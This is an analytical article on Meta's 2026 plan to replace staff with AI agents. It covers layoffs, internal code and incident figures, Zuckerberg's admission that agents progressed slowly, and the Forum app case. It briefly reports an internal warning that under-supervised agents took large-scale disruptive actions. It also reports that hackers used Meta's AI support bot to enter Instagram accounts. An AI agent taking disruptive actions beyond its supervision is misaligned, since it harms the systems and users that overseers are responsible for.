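In January 2026, Zuckerberg and his senior executives planned for AI to take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees. They called the plan Project OT, short for Organization Transformation. Katie Paul revealed it in a Reuters investigation on 26 August, using internal documents, recordings and conversations with more than 20 people. Small groups of "talent-dense" staff would supervise the AI agents, according to the extract in Slashdot's *How Meta's Plan To Replace Workers With AI Agents Fell Apart*.

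Executives explored scenarios that would shrink many teams by as much as 60%. To keep up its output, a team cut by 60% would need AI to do the missing 60% of the work, unless the remaining people produced more themselves. For those teams, the scenarios therefore depended on AI doing more than the half that Zuckerberg had forecast at LlamaCon.

Under an internal "AI-Native Playbook", pods of three to five people would replace product teams of 10 to 20 specialists, and engineers, designers and product managers would all become "builders", according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. Meta had already tried five pods in a pilot, each with two or three engineers and a designer. The pods built prototypes in four-week sprints instead of following six-month plans, TechSpot reported. At least 11 units had adopted pods by June 2026.

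Meta planned to restructure in two rounds, in May and November. On 20 May it laid off about 8,000 people, roughly 10% of its staff, and it moved another 7,000 into AI roles that week. The night before the layoffs, Zuckerberg stopped the planning for the November round.

Meta confirmed the project but told Reuters it had asked some teams to carry out a "scenario planning exercise". The scenarios always included the option of moving people to other jobs instead of dismissing them, according to Meta's response in Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*. Meta also said it had excluded several major units and had never intended to cut 60% of its whole workforce.

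The cancellation is only weak evidence that AI had failed to take over the work. By May, internal data already suggested that productivity gains were disappointing, but employees were also in revolt and some investors were questioning Meta's spending. Reuters could not establish which of these, if any, changed Zuckerberg's mind.

Meta laid off 8,000 people to offset its investment in AI infrastructure, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Cut 8,000 Jobs*, so the layoffs don't show that AI had replaced that many workers. Meta also shrank teams before it knew whether they could manage with fewer people. In a June memo, Zuckerberg explained that creating new roles had let Meta do this knowing that it "could transfer some people back" if it made mistakes, as News Times' *Zuckerberg says Meta made mistakes in AI workforce shift* (2026) reported.

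### Code changes and features

The Reuters investigation also included four internal figures, each comparing 2026 with 2025. They allow a rough comparison between the code Meta produced and what users received.

| What Meta counted | Increase in a year | Internal source |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | 220% | Andrew Bosworth's post in early June |
| Changes that reached users as new or improved features | 36% | The same post |
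| Major technical and security incidents | 40% | Other internal posts |
| Time employees spent repairing those incidents | 70% | Other internal posts |

Meta declined to comment on the internal data.

Meta was now making 320 code changes for every 100 it made a year earlier. If people were still making no more than 100 of those without AI, AI's share was at least 69%. The share would be below half only if people were making more than 160 without AI, a rise of more than 60%. Such a rise is unlikely, though hiring or conventional programs that edit code automatically could account for part of the growth.

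The same calculation for features gives a much lower minimum. If people alone would have delivered as many features as before, AI accounts for at least 36 of every 136 features, or 26%. Features are closer to what most people mean by "development" than code changes are, because a feature has to be designed, tested and released before anyone can use it.

Features grew by a factor of 1.36 and code changes by a factor of 3.2, so Meta was delivering about 0.43 times as many features per code change as a year earlier. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the 36% increase covers features for users, while the 220% increase covers internal platforms and infrastructure, where some changes were never meant to produce a feature.

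Incidents rose by 40% while code changes more than tripled. If the internal changes are a fair guide to the whole company, incidents per change fell by about 56%. However, each incident took about 21% more of employees' time on average (1.7/1.4 = 1.21). Meta's investigation agent may have saved time in the recommendation systems, but across the company employees did more repair work than before.

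### Why did features lag behind?

One possibility is that agents were producing a lot of code of little use. The figures also fit several more innocent explanations.

Code changes may have become smaller. If the average change had shrunk to 43% of its former size, 3.2 times as many changes would contain only 36% more code, matching the growth in features. If people were also still writing as much code as before, AI's 220 changes would contain only 26% of the new code. Meta has not published the sizes of the changes, so this explanation could account for all of the gap or almost none of it.

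Agents may also have been tidying old code. *Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (2025) found that engineers devoted over 14% of changes to improving existing code, including deleting unused code. Suppose 14 of the original 100 changes were of this kind and the other 86 grew by 36%, to 117. The remaining 203 changes would all have to be improvements, more than 14 times as many as before. Agents are well suited to routine tidying, but an increase that large is hard to believe without other evidence, so tidying probably explains only part of the gap.

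Delay is a more plausible cause. Engineers often have to change internal platforms before they can build a feature on them, and Meta's use of coding agents had jumped only in the last quarter of 2025. Some of the code from early 2026 may not have reached users by June. If delay was the main cause, features should have caught up later in the year. Zuckerberg reported faster work in October, but he gave no number to confirm it.

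The layoffs and reassignments could have slowed feature releases and made repairs harder. TechSpot reported that some engineering units had lost up to 30% of their staff by the end of May. But Bosworth wrote his post only about two weeks after the layoffs, so they can't explain much of a gap that had developed over a year.

By March, infrastructure teams were also reporting reliability problems linked to AI-generated code. In April, an internal post warned that agents without enough supervision were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". These warnings came before the layoffs and suggest that the agents were one cause of the incidents.

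In June, hackers used Meta's AI customer support bot to get into prominent Instagram accounts, including the dormant account of the Obama White House. This was the best-known failure of that period, but it is weaker evidence about AI-written code, because a serious security hole in an AI product doesn't establish that AI wrote the faulty code.

### Zuckerberg's admission and the view from engineering

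Zuckerberg told a staff meeting on 2 July that AI agents' progress over at least four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", according to Aaj TV's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*. He added that Meta's bets on its new structure "haven't come to fruition yet".

This is strong evidence that AI had taken over less work than Meta's leaders planned, because Zuckerberg had strong reasons to defend his restructuring and the large investment behind it. The four months he mentioned also include March and April, the end of his original forecast year. But he was describing how fast agents were improving, and they could already have been doing much of the work even if they improved more slowly than he hoped. He still expected more benefits within three to six months, or between early October 2026 and early January 2027.

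Gergely Orosz, a former software engineer who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, put more of the blame on management. He argued in *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (2026) that Meta had a high-performing engineering organization until around April 2026. In *The Pulse*, he wrote that infrastructure and product teams then lost 20% to 30% of their engineers to data labelling and other AI training work, on top of the layoffs. Some teams shrank by 30% to 40% and struggled with their workloads. He spoke to teams whose key engineers had left for AI training work, taking knowledge of the teams' systems with them.

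Orosz's account is partly opinion, and he was openly angry with Meta's leaders, but it describes work that people still did. For example, he thinks a team needs at least six engineers to take turns responding to urgent failures, so a pod of three to five would be too small even if agents wrote all of its code. In 2022, he also found surprisingly little automated testing at Meta compared with other large technology companies. If that was still true when agents multiplied the number of code changes, people would have had to catch more of the mistakes themselves.

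### The case of Forum

Zuckerberg's examples of one or two people doing the work of dozens suggest a much larger role for AI. They are hard to evaluate because he chose them and did not explain how he estimated the time saved. A small new project also has little old code to understand and few existing users to disrupt, so AI can do a larger share of the work.

Forum, Meta's app for Facebook groups, is a better-documented example. A small team built it from scratch with an AI agent, and in October 2026 Guo and colleagues explained how they divided the work.

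Engineers set the goals, and the team put considerable effort into breaking the work into precise specifications, because an agent could fail on an ambiguity that a person would resolve by intuition. The agent then planned a change, wrote the code, built and tested the app, and corrected its mistakes, repeating these steps as needed. Other agents used the live app as a person would, reading the screen and reporting anything that had stopped working. After the launch, agents also helped find the causes of problems.

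Engineers watched the agent's work, intervened when it went off course and approved everything that shipped. The agent attached test results and recordings to its changes to help engineers do this quickly. Guo and colleagues described this division of work as a target they had only partly reached. Some stages ran without a person, while others still needed an engineer in every cycle.

On Forum, AI helped with planning, testing and repair as well as writing code, and may well have done more than half of the work that engineers would once have done by hand. But the team measured success by whether changes worked and passed review, which doesn't show how much of the work AI did.

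Forum was also easier to build than most of Meta's software. The app runs on top of Facebook Groups, according to The Next Web's *Forum is Meta's new Facebook Groups app* (2026), so the team could rely on a service Meta had already built. It appeared in Apple's App Store on 22 May 2026, about three weeks after the forecast year ended, and Meta said then that it was still testing it, according to PPC Land's *Meta Forum app quietly launches as Reddit rival with AI-powered groups feed* (2026). An agent that can build most of a new app may be much less useful on the older systems that billions of people use, where a mistake can do far more damage.
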